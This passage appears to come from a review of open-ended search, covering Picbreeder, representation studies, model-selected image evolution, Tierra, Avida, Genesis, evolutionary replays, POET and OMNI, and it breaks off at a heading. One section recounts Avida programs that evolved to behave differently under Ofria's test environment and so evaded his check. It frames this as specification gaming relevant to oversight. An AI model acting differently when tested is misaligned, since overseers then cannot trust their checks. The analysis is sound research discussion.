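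Woolley and Stanley tested this experimentally in 2011. They made each of six finished Picbreeder images the objective of an automated search that used the site's own software. NEAT and this type of network had already produced all six images, so a failure could not mean that they were incapable of producing them.

The program scored each candidate by comparing it with the target at 128 × 128 pixels, on the brightness of each pixel and on how brightness changed between neighbouring pixels. For a feature with value c in the candidate and t in the target, the difference was

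d(c, t) = 1 − e^(−5|c − t|).

The program averaged d over all the features to get an error, err, and set the fitness to 1 − err². A run succeeded if its fitness rose above 0.75. Each target had 20 runs of up to 30,000 generations, with 150 candidates per generation.

| Target | Runs that matched it | Mean generations when matched | Generations on Picbreeder | Mean connections when matched | Connections on Picbreeder |
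|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple pattern | 14 of 20 | 3,774 | 1 | 23.4 | 5 |
| Crescent | 11 of 20 | 3,500 | 12 | 26.4 | 7 |
| Eye | 1 of 20 | 4,840 | 12 | 24 | 16 |
| Warp | 0 of 20 | none matched | 5 | none matched | 12 |
| Butterfly | 0 of 20 | none matched | 90 | none matched | 75 |
| Skull | 0 of 20 | none matched | 74 | none matched | 57 |

A full run tested 4.5 million candidates without finding the skull. On Picbreeder, 74 generations of 15 pictures come to 1,110.

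The measure of similarity used in the experiment flattens out quickly. A feature that is wrong by 0.5 already counts as 0.92, and one that is wrong by 1 counts as 0.99, so a candidate gains little by becoming slightly less wrong where it is very wrong. But Woolley and Stanley argue that a more accurate measure would make matters worse, because the first seven generations or so of the original eye look nothing like an eye and would be penalised more heavily. They also checked that the measure could guide a search. When they supplied the correct wiring for the simple pattern and let evolution adjust only the connection strengths, 19 of 20 runs succeeded.

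A more serious problem with comparing the two searches is that Woolley and Stanley chose their targets from pictures that people had already found. The visitors who bred the skull could have ended up with any of thousands of other pictures and still succeeded, whereas the automated search had to reproduce the skull. Woolley and Stanley themselves say that a person would find it virtually impossible to breed the skull again from scratch. They suggest judging Picbreeder by its steady supply of interesting pictures instead. That seems to me the right standard for such a system, but it means the experiment doesn't show that searching without a target is a better way to reach a particular picture.

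The other finding is that when the automated search did match a picture, its network had more connections than the original. Woolley and Stanley attribute this to the objective, arguing that a score for resemblance rewards small local repairs, each of which adds a bit of structure. But the settings of the runs may have had as much to do with the size as the objective did, because the search produced networks of much the same size whatever the target. The ten networks they list for the simple pattern have 20 to 27 connections, far more than the original needed, and the ten for the skull have 22 to 29, about half as many as the original.

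Eight years later, Gaier, Asteroth and Mouret (2019), in *Are quality diversity algorithms better at generating stepping stones than objective-based search?*, tried the same challenge with quality-diversity search, which keeps the best candidate of each of many kinds. They report that it "far outperforms" objective-based search at matching the pictures users had evolved, and they attribute this to the stepping stones it preserves.

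*Can the Problem-Solving Benefits of Quality Diversity Be Obtained Without Explicit Diversity* (2023) describes the comparison as one between MAP-Elites and a single objective of image similarity, so the search still had a target. The earlier failures therefore had much to do with how the search used its target, and keeping a varied collection helped without giving the target up. *MAP-Elites enables Powerful Stepping Stones and Diversity for Modular Robotics* (2020) offers some support from robotics. The ancestors of the robots that MAP-Elites evolved covered more of the search space than the ancestors of robots from two other algorithms, and the ancestors' variety and quality helped predict how well the final robots performed.

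### Inside the networks

Ordinary gradient descent can train a network to draw the skull without much trouble. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025), Kumar, Clune, Lehman and Stanley used this to compare networks that draw the same picture but were produced differently. The comparison comes from leading advocates of open-ended search, including Lehman and Stanley.

They took the Picbreeder networks for the skull, a butterfly and an apple, and rewrote each as a conventional layered network that performs the same computation. For each picture, they then trained a second network with the same layers to match every pixel, starting from random weights (the strengths of its connections) and running for 100,000 steps. The second network's picture looks the same as the original.

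The two networks look very different inside. Each neuron has a value at every pixel, so Kumar and colleagues could draw its output as a picture. In the Picbreeder skull, symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and different neurons correspond to the outline, eyes, nose and mouth. In the trained copy, the two halves become symmetrical only in the final layer. The earlier layers contain a patchwork of patterns, many of which look little like a skull.

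Kumar and colleagues also changed one weight at a time and redrew the picture. In the Picbreeder skull, one weight opens and closes the mouth and another makes an eye wink. In the apple, a single weight swings the stem around the top of the fruit. Changing a weight in the trained skull usually breaks the symmetry and distorts the picture in ways that don't correspond to any recognizable change.

They call the disorder in the trained copies a *fractured entangled representation*. "Fractured" means the network computes the same thing separately in several places, such as once for each side of the skull. "Entangled" means features that ought to be independent affect one another, as when a change to the apple's stem also alters its body. The ideal opposite is a *unified factored representation*, which handles each regularity once and keeps independent features from affecting one another. They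 hypothesize that training towards a specific objective tends to produce the fractured kind.

The difference between the networks persists when they use more conventional neurons, and when Kumar and colleagues change many weights at once in random directions. They selected the paper's examples of weight changes to show both methods at their best, but they have published the full set.

Extending this to large language models is much more speculative. In one of Kumar and colleagues' examples, GPT-3 correctly added pencils, pens and erasers in three trials out of three but failed every time with chickens, ducks and geese. They take this as a sign that it used separate procedures for the same sum. GPT-4 no longer makes the mistake, and they acknowledge that the cause is unclear. It may have learned a single procedure for adding, or just seen enough examples to cover the gap. Good answers can't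 settle the matter, since both networks draw the skull perfectly.

### What else differed

The Picbreeder networks and their copies differed in much more than the objective. NEAT started with tiny networks and added parts gradually, while gradient descent started with a full-sized network in which every neuron in one layer connects to every neuron in the next. Kumar and colleagues tried gradient descent on the skull's original, sparser wiring, but all three attempts got stuck, so they have no trained skull network with the same wiring as the evolved one.

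Over generations of mutation, visitors' choices had also favored networks that still produced appealing pictures after they changed. The trained copies did not go through this selection. A single finished picture of a skull also doesn't show that mouths open and close, and Kumar and colleagues do not settle whether training on many skull pictures would produce a more orderly network.

People chose which pictures to evolve, and Kumar and colleagues think they tended to pick basic regularities such as symmetry early on, partly because people find them beautiful. This explains the tidy networks well, but it makes the result weaker evidence that dropping the objective removes human-shaped bias. The "meaningful" changes are the ones a person would want to make to a skull, and the network that makes them was selected by people over 74 generations.

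Kumar and colleagues argue that the absence of an objective matters more than NEAT. They cite Woolley and Stanley's experiment, which used NEAT with a target and produced bloated networks. This evidence is relevant, but the number of connections is only a rough guide to how well a network is organised. A stronger test would use NEAT to evolve the same picture with and without a target, then change the weights of both networks in the same way.

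*Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) restates the hypothesis in causal terms. Two networks can produce all the same observed outputs and still respond differently when someone intervenes on their internal parts. This explains precisely why ordinary tests miss the problem, though it doesn't settle whether the objective causes it.

Earle and colleagues, whose group includes Kumar, followed up more directly by examining a skull that NEAT had evolved with an AI model choosing the parents. Changing the network's weights altered the picture fairly smoothly, and the results mostly still looked like skulls, but no single weight neatly opened the mouth or closed an eye. The network fell somewhere between the two that Kumar and colleagues had compared. This is only one skull, and cruder than the original, but it suggests that evolution without a target image can produce some of the smoothness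 without human selectors. Neatly separated features may require human selectors, or just more refinement.

### Models in place of visitors

Earle and colleagues wanted to recreate Picbreeder's conditions without people, so they rebuilt the system around vision-language models, which take text and images as input. They used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro for the main experiments. In each session, a model received a sample of 100 pictures from the archive and either branched from one or started from scratch. It then chose parents for 20 generations and published one picture with a title. Separate instances of the model rated the published pictures from 1 to 5, and the ratings influenced which pictures appeared in later sessions.

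Earle and colleagues ran each setting with six random seeds, for 2,000 sessions per run. They compared the runs with records of 9,758 pictures published on the original site and with a baseline in which the program made every choice at random. They also tried giving the models personalities by starting each session with one of 1,000 one-line traits written by another model, such as acting like a child collecting shiny pebbles.

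They measured four things:

- *Semantic recall* is how well the archive covers a list of 1,824 names of everyday objects, according to a model that compares pictures with words.
- *Visual coverage* is how widely the pictures spread out in a model's space of visual features.
- *Semantic coverage* is the same for one-sentence captions of the pictures, which Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote.
- *Tree balance* is how evenly the family tree branches. It is low when most pictures descend from a few favourites.

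| Who chose | Semantic recall | Visual coverage | Semantic coverage | Tree balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.089 | 0.681 | 0.730 | 0.363 |
| Random choice | 0.080 | 0.612 | 0.692 | 0.540 |
| Default model | 0.087 | 0.614 | 0.696 | 0.235 |
| Model with 1,000 personalities | 0.088 | 0.665 | 0.734 | 0.476 |

The default model was nearly as good as people at producing recognisable objects, but its pictures were hardly more varied than those from random choice, and the small differences in the two coverage scores are within the margin of error. With 1,000 personalities, variety rose close to the human level on one measure and slightly above it on the other, although that lead is also too small to mean much. High tree balance isn't good in itself, since random branching scores highest.

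The models also had a kind of goal. Earle and colleagues describe their agents as having no explicit objectives, but they instructed each model to "evolve images that resemble familiar real-world objects" and set colour quotas, including one that 64 per cent of the final archive should be in colour. No instruction named a particular picture, so the search still had no fixed endpoint. But semantic recall measures almost exactly what the models were instructed to do, which makes the default model's near-human score less impressive.

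The personalities added more goals. Earle and colleagues asked for traits that avoided explicit goals, but ten of the 40 examples they print begin with "You are searching for", followed by something like the yellow of a lemon rind or a kite-like shape.

### Duplicates, favourites and noise

With its default settings, the model filled its archives with dozens of trivial variations on the same few forms, especially those resembling foxes and fishbones. Earle and colleagues had at first let the models decide when to publish, but the models published almost immediately and ended the session, so the researchers fixed the session length at 20 generations.

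A model that could see only the current pictures published many duplicates. Letting it also see the previous step helped a great deal, but showing it ten previous steps made the results worse again, and several of those runs filled up with nearly photorealistic soda cans seen from above.

The models also repeatedly chose the same images as parents, which is why the family tree in the default setting is so unbalanced. Replacing a quarter of the model's choices within sessions with random ones raised visual coverage from 0.614 to 0.638 without lowering recall, but did little to stop the model from branching repeatedly from the same pictures. Even when every choice within a session was random, the model still branched from one picture clearly more often than from any other.

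Earle and colleagues compare the ancestry of a car picture from each system. The human lineage passed through a face, an eye and a frog. The model's car descended from an abstract bird, a car seat, a dashboard and a bonnet ornament, so after the bird, every ancestor was related to cars. They chose this pair as an illustration, but it fits their broader impression that people took bigger leaps between published pictures.

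Giving the models ten personalities led them to divide up the archive. One, whose trait was to search for the dry red of terracotta, published a large set of nearly identical red-brown rectangles. Dividing up the archive was harder with 1,000 personalities, because a model's preferred kind of picture was less likely to appear in the sample it branched from, so it often had to branch from pictures it would not otherwise have chosen.

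The larger groups had a different problem: 10 to 20 per cent of the pictures in their archives were dense, meaningless patterns, mostly grey, which were almost absent from the other settings. Some traits, such as a liking for bad television reception, strongly favoured these patterns. Earle and colleagues also suspect that the patterns act like adversarial images, which cause a model to detect things that people don't see. A model playing a role may identify its theme in a picture that shows nothing.

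These noise images scored very highly for semantic coverage, which helps explain why the 1,000 personalities scored slightly higher than people on that measure. Gemini 2.5 Pro both chose the pictures and wrote the captions used to calculate the score. If it reads meaning into noise when choosing pictures, it may well do the same when captioning them, and those imaginary differences would then count as variety.

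### Whose taste selected the pictures

Among the Picbreeder experiments, replacing people with models reveals the most about bias. Earle and colleagues kept the type of network and the evolutionary algorithm but had models select the pictures, and the resulting archives were different. The choice of model also mattered. Gemini 3 Pro, though newer, kept selecting mushroom-like shapes and did worse than Gemini 2.5 Pro, while two smaller Qwen models produced almost nothing but noise. The comparison with people is less controlled, because the original visitors had no instructions to make familiar objects, could browse the whole site and could continue for as long as they liked, in one case for 765 generations.

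Human expectations still shaped the pictures even though there was no target. Visitors liked faces, animals and symmetry, so their choices produced many pictures with these features. When models made the selections instead, their own tendencies and the instructions people had written for them shaped the archive.

The format of the networks favoured certain pictures before anyone made a selection. Secretan and colleagues say that Picbreeder avoids the aesthetic bias of earlier systems, which built in ready-made effects such as blurs. That may be true of blurs, but Woolley and Stanley say that the distance input gives the networks "a bias towards appealing images" because it makes circular patterns easy to draw. The Gaussian function makes mirror symmetry easy too. Selecting pictures at random still produced these tendencies.

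Picbreeder was easier to oversee because a person looked at the pictures before each selection. Nobody could have predicted that a face would lead to a car, but visitors were very likely to breed faces, and the saved ancestry lets anyone trace how a picture evolved. If Kumar and colleagues are right, the search without a target also produced the networks that are easier to inspect and adjust.

The automated version still records each picture's ancestry and adds a sentence or two of reasoning for each choice, though Earle and colleagues warn that this reasoning may be unreliable. No person looks at the pictures during the search. The archives with 1,000 personalities scored slightly above the human archive on semantic coverage, but the researchers had to look at the images to see how many were noise.

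## Digital evolution with no fitness function

Unlike Picbreeder, where a person or a model chose which pictures would have offspring, some digital worlds let programs reproduce without anyone selecting them. A program has descendants if it copies itself before the system deletes it, and researchers watch which programs spread. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes how the programs compete for processor time or storage space, much as organisms compete for food. Researchers mostly build such worlds to study evolution, not to solve engineering problems.

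### Tierra and its parasites

The ecologist Thomas Ray presented Tierra in 1991. His paper *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms* treats processor time as the programs' energy and computer memory as their material. The memory was a block of 60,000 instructions, according to Messenger's *Digital Darwinism* (1992), an article from Ray's university.

Ray wrote the first program by hand, and it only copied itself into free memory. Each program gets a ration of processor time, so one that copies itself in fewer steps leaves more offspring. Random changes to the memory act as mutations. When the memory fills up, a routine called the reaper deletes old or faulty programs.

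Parasites soon appeared in most runs. These mutants had lost some of the instructions needed for copying and ran a neighbour's instead. Some hosts then became immune. Others became hyperparasites, which took over parasites' processor time by making the parasites copy them. A few runs produced programs that could reproduce only in groups. In one run, a single ancestor gave rise to more than 29,000 kinds of program.

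Ray hadn't written any of these ways of life into Tierra, which makes it a good example of how evolution without a goal can produce results its designer didn't expect. But he had made parasites possible by letting programs run each other's code. Tim Taylor and John Hallam built a similar world called Cosmos, in which programs can't read each other's code and can only exchange messages. In *Studying Evolution with Self-Replicating Computer Programs*, Taylor and Hallam (1997) report that early runs of Cosmos turned out somewhat differently from similar runs of Tierra. They see this as a sign that such worlds are sensitive to the details of the programming language, which a person designs.

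### Avida and a test that stopped working

Avida, another system of self-copying programs, dates from the early 1990s. Researchers also usually start it with a hand-written program, and the way that first program copies itself affects how complex its descendants can become.

Avida also rewards programs that perform certain computations by running their code faster, which lets them copy themselves faster. Avida doesn't use a score to decide which programs reproduce, but a researcher pushes evolution in a particular direction by choosing which computations earn the extra speed.

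Charles Ofria, one of Avida's developers, was studying how programs cope with high mutation rates. He wanted to keep the benefits of tasks out of his results, so he tried to stop copying speeds from improving. The system paused at every mutation, timed the mutant's copying in a separate test environment and deleted the mutant if it copied faster than its parent. Copying speeds stayed level at first but later began to rise.

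Ofria discovered that his test environment always supplied the same inputs. Some programs had evolved to stop copying when they received those inputs, so they passed the test and then copied faster in the main environment. He changed the test to supply the same random mix of inputs as the main environment. This helped, but programs that performed the rewarded tasks only some of the time then began to spread. A program that performed them half the time had a 50 per cent chance of passing. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking copying speeds along each line of descent and deleting any program that would have copied faster than its ancestors.

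Lehman and colleagues compare the programs to animals that play dead in front of a predator, but the programs didn't need a goal of deceiving anyone. Mutation produced some programs whose speed depended on their inputs. The test deleted those that were fast during the test and spared those that were fast only afterwards, which then multiplied. A check that determines what survives becomes part of the selection pressure, and programs can evolve to evade it without representing the check or the person who wrote it. Ofria's last fix worked because the speed he measured was the speed that mattered.

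Lehman and colleagues chose this story and 31 others from 90 submissions for being surprising, so the story shows that this can happen but not how often. They see the collection as evidence that digital evolution does not "blindly reflect the desires and biases" of its creators. That seems right, but many of the surprises come from searches that had a fitness function, so they don't show that removing it is what produces surprises.

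The story is also a counterexample to a recent argument for removing rewards. In *Cultivating Machine Intelligence*, Zare (2026) proposes growing AI in a world where units survive by processing information efficiently enough to make up for the energy they use. Zare argues that replacing rewards with the physics of the environment makes specification gaming against human intent "structurally impossible". Ofria's programs had no reward function, yet they passed his test in a way that defeated its purpose.

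Zare could reply that Ofria caused the problem by adding a human check to the world's own physics. But anyone who wants such a system to be safe or useful has to check something. Zare also concedes that the energy rule is "a designed selection criterion". A programmer has to write it, and simulated physics can have loopholes. Lehman and colleagues describe virtual swimmers, evolved by Karl Sims, that gained free energy by twitching small body parts to exploit errors in the simulation. The swimmers had a fitness function, but selection would favour the same trick in a world where survival depends on energy.

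### Genesis

Sharma built Genesis to test whether evolution can continue without any fitness function. Three mechanisms replace it: physical constraints (such as the penalty on long genomes), a regulator that keeps most agents viable, and an archive that reintroduces old genotypes.

The length penalty is 5 for a genome of length 100 and 40 for one of length 400. The program also penalizes particular features and enforces hard limits on resources. It chooses survivors by comparing agents on their three qualities. One agent dominates another if it is at least as good on all three and better on at least one. The regulator adjusts the strictness of the constraints in proportion to how far viability is from its target. The archive mechanism restores old genotypes and cuts back lineages that become dominant.

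Sharma also devised measures of whether anything is evolving. The main one is the share of genome changes that persist for more than 500 generations. A run counts as sustained if the median share is at least 0.1. A second measure estimates the complexity of the agents' expressed traits by how much a compression program can shrink a description of them. Sharma calls growth open-ended only if this complexity keeps rising, and no Genesis experiment has met that standard.

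The first experiment had 12 runs of 10,000 generations, with 512 agents in each. The populations initially evolved under an external fitness score, which Sharma gradually withdrew. Activity continued in seven of the 12 runs. Sharma gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of 30.2 to 82.5 per cent for the true rate and names the Wilson method, though the standard Wilson formula gives about 32 to 81 per cent. With either interval, the experiment does not establish whether activity usually survives or usually dies out.

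Genesis did significantly better than random search, fixed constraints, novelty search and MAP-Elites. However, Sharma doesn't report how many runs of those methods met the threshold, and those methods aren't designed to make genetic changes last. The archive in Genesis might also raise the score directly, because putting old genotypes back into the population restores old changes. Sharma doesn't report how many of the lasting changes came from the archive. Removing either the archive or the regulator raised the failure rate from 41.7 per cent to over 90 per cent. The paper gives no confidence intervals for those figures, but they suggest that evolution without a fitness function depended heavily on two mechanisms that a person had added to keep it going.

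Complexity levelled off between 140 and 155 in every successful run. Sharma concludes that activity without a fitness function is possible but doesn't automatically become open-ended.

The second experiment tested a possible way past this ceiling. In nature, organisms change their surroundings, as beavers do, and the changed surroundings then affect how they evolve. In this experiment, agents could deposit a chemical, which spread over a block of nine squares and outlasted them. Sharma compared ten real runs with ten sham runs, in which the deposit had no effect. Each run lasted 50,000 generations.

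The chemical built up to an average level of 0.48 in the real runs and stayed at zero in the sham runs, but it made no difference to what the agents did. The complexity of their action sequences averaged 0.068 in both groups, and the complexity of their traits was 0.00 in both.

Sharma reads this as evidence that changing the environment isn't enough by itself to break through the ceiling. The comparison supports the narrower finding that the agents' behaviour did not respond to the chemical. But the earlier runs had levelled off at 140 to 155, while neither group here rose above zero, a drop Sharma doesn't explain. Because neither group came near the ceiling, the comparison can't show whether changing the environment would have helped a population pass it.

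In a third experiment, Sharma gave the agents the kind of genome used to generate Picbreeder's pictures and also protected new structures from immediate competition. The real and sham runs began to differ in genome size and number of species. Sharma calls this result preliminary because it rests on two random seeds and 500 generations. The runs are also too short for Sharma's main measure, which requires changes to last more than 500 generations.

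All the evidence comes from one short paper by one researcher, Sharma, who designed both the system and the measures of its success. Sharma has published the code and data, so others can check the results, and is unusually open about the negative ones.

Genesis has no single score to maximise, but Sharma chose its physical costs, its viability target of 70 to 90 per cent and the rules of its archive. Sharma plans to restore an objective at a higher level in the next version, by letting 100 simulated worlds, each with its own physics, reproduce in proportion to the complexity they sustain. The agents in those worlds would still have no score.

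### Running evolution again

If this kind of evolution had the same outcome every time, an overseer could learn what to expect by watching one run. In 1989, the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould asked whether life on Earth would evolve the same way if its history were replayed. He doubted that anything like human beings would evolve again.

In *Contingency and determinism in evolution*, Blount, Lenski and Losos (2018) point out that Gould described two different experiments. In one, evolution restarts from identical conditions, and any differences in the outcome come from chance. In the other, something small is changed at the start to see how much later events depend on it. For an overseer, the first shows how well a trial run predicts the next run, and the second how well experience with one starting point carries over to another.

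Taylor and Hallam carried out the first experiment with Cosmos in 1998. Their paper *Replaying the Tape* describes 19 runs that differed only in the seed of the random number generator. Each run started with the same 64 programs, had room for at most 800, and lasted 300,000 time steps. They tracked 12 measures and compared every pair of runs at ten points in time. For each pair, they tested how often randomly swapping the two runs' values at each point would give an average difference as large as the real one.

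Five measures, including age at death and the number of accurate copies a program made, showed no trend and were much the same in most runs. The other seven changed over time. For four of those seven, the table shows how many of the other 18 runs each run differed from significantly, on average.

| Measure | Differences at the 5% level | Differences at the 0.1% level | Differences in rate of change, 5% level |
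|---|---|---|---|
| Number of kinds of program | 13.26 | 6.32 | 0.42 |
| Program length | 12.32 | 0 | 0 |
| Time between copies | 10.21 | 0 | 0 |
| Evolutionary activity | 8.42 | 2.11 | 0.11 |

(Evolutionary activity adds up how common each surviving kind of program has been since it first appeared.)

Many of the differences disappeared under the stricter test, so Taylor and Hallam estimate that each run really differed from about six to ten of the others, or between a third and a half. The runs were almost indistinguishable in how much each measure changed from one point to the next (final column). Taylor and Hallam infer that evolution proceeded in much the same way in every run, while small early differences accumulated into different outcomes. This is plausible, though a test with so few points per pair could miss real differences.

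The kinds of improvement also recurred across runs. In the programs that Taylor and Hallam examined, most useful mutations either removed redundant instructions or added instructions for collecting energy. Someone who had watched one run would have had a good idea of the kinds of change to expect in the next, but a poor idea of exactly where it would end up.

Taylor and Hallam turned this into a rule for planning experiments. If a rerun has at most a two-thirds chance of matching the original, the chance that eight reruns all match it is at most (2/3)⁸, or about 4 per cent. They therefore recommend nine runs in total, to be reasonably sure of seeing at least two kinds of outcome. Nine runs wouldn't reliably reveal a rare outcome. Cosmos programs interacted very little, and Taylor and Hallam suggest repeating the experiment in worlds such as Tierra, where interactions are stronger.

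### Chance, history and adaptation

The second kind of experiment starts from several populations that evolved independently. *Replaying Life's Virtual Tape* (Bundy, 2021) describes evolutionary change as a combination of adaptation (from selection), chance (from random variation) and history (from inheritance). To separate them, researchers can make copies of each population and move all the copies to the same new environment. An improvement that all the copies share points to adaptation. Differences between copies of the same population come from chance, and consistent differences between copies of different populations come from history.

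Wagenaar and Adami applied this approach to digital organisms in *Influence of chance, history, and adaptation on digital evolution* (2004). Their populations adapted quickly to new environments, but their history still significantly affected their fitness. Adaptation mattered most when the new environment was very different from the old one, and was slower when the two were similar, where history mattered more.

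Later experiments with digital organisms also varied how long the populations had spent in their first environment. When the old and new environments overlapped, history affected fitness as much as adaptation did in the populations with the longest pasts. When the two environments favoured different traits, adaptation mattered more than history, even for populations with a long past. In both cases, genome length depended mostly on history and chance, which suggests that selection on it was weak. Selection therefore made outcomes more repeatable in the traits it acted on strongly, while other traits could drift.

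### What recurs in bacteria

The most detailed evidence comes from living organisms. Blount and colleagues surveyed 51 laboratory studies of 17 species and found that populations that start out alike tend to reach similar levels of fitness, but vary more in their traits and still more in their genes. Outcomes also become less alike as the starting populations become less closely related. Blount and colleagues chose the studies for their variety and didn't combine the results statistically, so their survey can't be used to estimate what fraction of evolution is repeatable.

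In the longest of these experiments, researchers founded 12 populations of the bacterium *E. coli* from a single clone in 1988 and have grown them for more than 65,000 generations. All 12 evolved higher fitness, faster growth and larger cells. Beneficial mutations often affected the same genes in different populations, but the exact DNA changes were rarely the same.

After more than 31,000 generations, only one of the 12 *E. coli* populations had gained the ability to grow on citrate when oxygen is present. *E. coli* normally can't do this, even though the liquid in the flasks contains citrate. Using samples frozen along the way, Blount and colleagues restarted evolution from 16 points in that population's past and replayed it thousands of times. The ability evolved again only in bacteria from generation 20,000 or later. An earlier mutation must have made it possible, and some of the mutations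 involved seem to have spread because they helped the bacteria grow on acetate, a different food. Someone selecting for growth on citrate would have had no reason to keep these stepping stones.

Blount and colleagues suggest that repeatability depends on how many good solutions an environment offers and how easily evolution can move between them. They acknowledge that this explanation could be circular, because researchers usually learn which solutions are available from the outcomes. The explanation is therefore of little use to an overseer before the first few runs.

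Agreement between runs can also be misleading. Blount and colleagues report that populations with similar fitness in the conditions where they evolved often perform differently on other foods. Selection had never tested the mutations responsible for these differences on those foods. Ecoffet and colleagues propose forking runs as a safety test. Researchers who tried this would also need to compare the copies in unfamiliar conditions.

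## Systems that invent their own tasks and goals

Programs in Tierra, Avida and Genesis evolved in environments that a person had designed. Some newer systems also generate the environments. They invent tasks, train agents on them and build further tasks on the ones the agents have learned. Researchers hope the agents will learn skills that nobody would have thought to train. The agents still learn from a reward, which is an explicit objective. The search is open-ended in its choice of tasks or, in a system from 2026, in its choice of the rewards themselves.

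### POET's obstacle courses

Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019), in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, describe a system that evolves obstacle courses for a simulated two-legged walker while training walkers to cross them. A small neural network controls each walker. A course amounts to a few numbers, which set the height of the stumps, the width of the gaps, the height and number of the steps, and the roughness of the ground. POET starts with one flat course and one untrained walker, and repeats three operations:

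1. It mutates the numbers of courses whose walkers already score at least 200, which gives new courses.
2. It trains every walker a little further on its own course.
3. At intervals, it tries the walkers on one another's courses. If a visitor does better than the resident, a copy of the visitor takes over.

To meet the minimal criterion for a new course, the walker that would start on it must score between 50 and 300 there, which excludes courses that are too hard or too easy at that point in the run. If too many courses qualify, POET prefers the most novel ones according to one passage of the paper, and the ones with the lowest scores according to another. It keeps 20 courses active and drops the oldest to make room for new ones.

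Wang and colleagues fixed the rest, including the walker's body, the types of obstacle and the reward. On every course, a walker that stays upright earns, at each time step,

130 × forward movement − 5 × change in tilt − 0.00035 × motor effort,

and a fall costs 100 points. A course counts as solved when a walker reaches the end with at least 230 points. Each walker is therefore the product of a directed search, and only the courses are open-ended. Wang and colleagues leave the idea of evolving a separate reward for each course to future work.

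POET's range is easy to foresee because every possible course is a setting of a few numbers with known maximums, and every walker earns its reward for moving forward. The route to a skill is much harder to predict. In one run, the walker on the flat course learned to move in a crouch. POET copied it to a new course with small stumps, where it kept stumbling until it learned to stand up and jump. POET then moved the upright walker back to the flat course, where further training brought its score to 349, compared with 309 for the crouching walker with the same amount of training. A designer would probably not have added stumps to improve a walker's performance on flat ground, even though most people would have wanted the upright gait that resulted.

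### POET compared with direct training

To test whether the detours were necessary, Wang and colleagues trained new walkers from scratch on courses that POET had solved, using the same learning algorithm. The best scores from five attempts at each course were 17.9 on a course with wide gaps, 39.6 on rough ground and 13.6 among high stumps, all far below 230. The walkers learned to move forward and then stop in front of a difficult obstacle, because standing still avoids the penalty for falling. Pursuing the reward had left them stuck, as in the cul-de-sac in Lehman and Stanley's maze.

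In a second comparison, Wang and colleagues trained the walkers on a conventional curriculum that began on flat ground and made the obstacles harder step by step, towards the difficulty of the target course. They sorted the targets into three levels of difficulty by how many of three thresholds (for stumps, gaps and roughness) each exceeded. The curriculum often succeeded at the lowest level but fell well short at the other two.

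Both comparisons favour POET because the targets were courses it had already solved. Woolley and Stanley's experiment with finished Picbreeder pictures had the same problem. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that POET can't guarantee reaching a target chosen in advance. The curriculum was also given only as many training steps as POET used along the target's line of descent, which leaves out the computation POET used on courses and walkers that contributed nothing.

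In a fairer test, POET generated its own courses as usual but could not exchange walkers between them. Without the exchange, it solved no course at the highest level, and the courses it did solve covered significantly less of the space of possible courses. The exchange clearly matters, which supports the argument about stepping stones. The test provides little evidence about human-shaped bias, because people designed the obstacles and the reward in both versions.

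POET can also exhaust its small space of courses. Wang and colleagues note that the system can eventually reach the maximum difficulty, and the follow-up paper *Enhanced POET* (2020) describes the original as still struggling to balance creativity with optimisation. A larger space would remove the limit on difficulty but make it harder to choose among the possible tasks.

### Endless trivial tasks

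One common way to choose tasks is by learning progress, which is how much an agent's success rate on a task has changed lately. Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023), in *OMNI*, calculate it from two running averages of the success rate, one that responds quickly and one that responds slowly. Leaving aside some adjustments, learning progress is the difference between them:

learning progress = |recent average − slower average|.

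If the recent average is 0.5 and the slower one is 0.3, learning progress is 0.2 and the agent should keep practising. Learning progress is 0 for an impossible task, where both averages stay at 0, and for a fully mastered task, where both stay at 1. The measure therefore steers training towards tasks the agent is still learning.

However, learning progress can be as high on a slight variation of an old skill as on a useful new one. An agent that has learned to collect two pieces of wood can make progress on collecting three, then four. Zhang and colleagues imagine a household robot that rearranges the silverware forever because each new arrangement is learnable.

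Other formulas have similar problems. Rewarding novelty can produce many solutions that differ only superficially, as happened when Lehman and Stanley removed two walls from their maze. Another method selects tasks with a large gap between the best score so far and the average score. If the outcome depends on luck, that gap may never close, so the method can favour noisy tasks from which the agent has little to learn.

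### Asking a language model what is interesting

OMNI selects tasks using both learning progress and a language model's judgement of what is interesting. The researchers call the language model a model of interestingness. They give it a description of the environment, a list of tasks the agent already does well and a list of candidate tasks. They tell it that the aim is to learn as many interestingly different skills as possible, and ask which candidates people would find interesting. OMNI then multiplies the sampling weight of every task judged "boring" by 0.001.

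Suppose 15 interesting tasks and 90 boring ones all have the same learning progress. Without the model, 86 per cent of the training goes to boring tasks. With it, the boring tasks have a combined weight of 0.09, against 15 for the interesting ones, so their share falls to about 0.6 per cent.

Those are the numbers of interesting and boring tasks in the first experiment, which used Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft. Zhang and colleagues also added 1,023 tasks that the agent always failed. The second experiment used BabyAI, a grid world with coloured balls, boxes and keys. In the third, GPT-4 invented tasks for a simulated robot in a kitchen. The table gives the median number of tasks that agents learned over ten runs.

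| Environment | Learning progress and language model | Learning progress alone | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crafter | 82 | 55 | 4 |
| BabyAI | 8 | 4 | 1 |
| Kitchen | 13 | 2 | 0 |

(A task counted as learned at a success rate of 20 per cent in Crafter and BabyAI, and 60 per cent in the kitchen.)

In Crafter, the researchers themselves chose 15 tasks unrelated to survival as the interesting ones, and made the boring ones by changing quantities, as in "collect 7 wood". OMNI did almost as well as a version that used the researchers' own classification. This shows that GPT-3, the model in that experiment, could recognise a repeat, but the experiment didn't test whether it could identify a promising new idea.

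More impressively, OMNI's agents rarely practised the boring tasks but still learned more of them, about 68 compared with 46 under learning progress alone. Skills from more varied tasks seem to have carried over, a benefit that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of what is interesting.

The kitchen experiment is harder to interpret. The two methods without the language model combined conditions at random, so a single task could require the robot to break an egg, put a potato in the sink and slice some bread. GPT-4 proposed simpler tasks, such as picking up a knife. Much of its advantage may have come from suggesting tasks the robot could learn, whether or not they were interesting.

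### Why the researchers wanted human judgement

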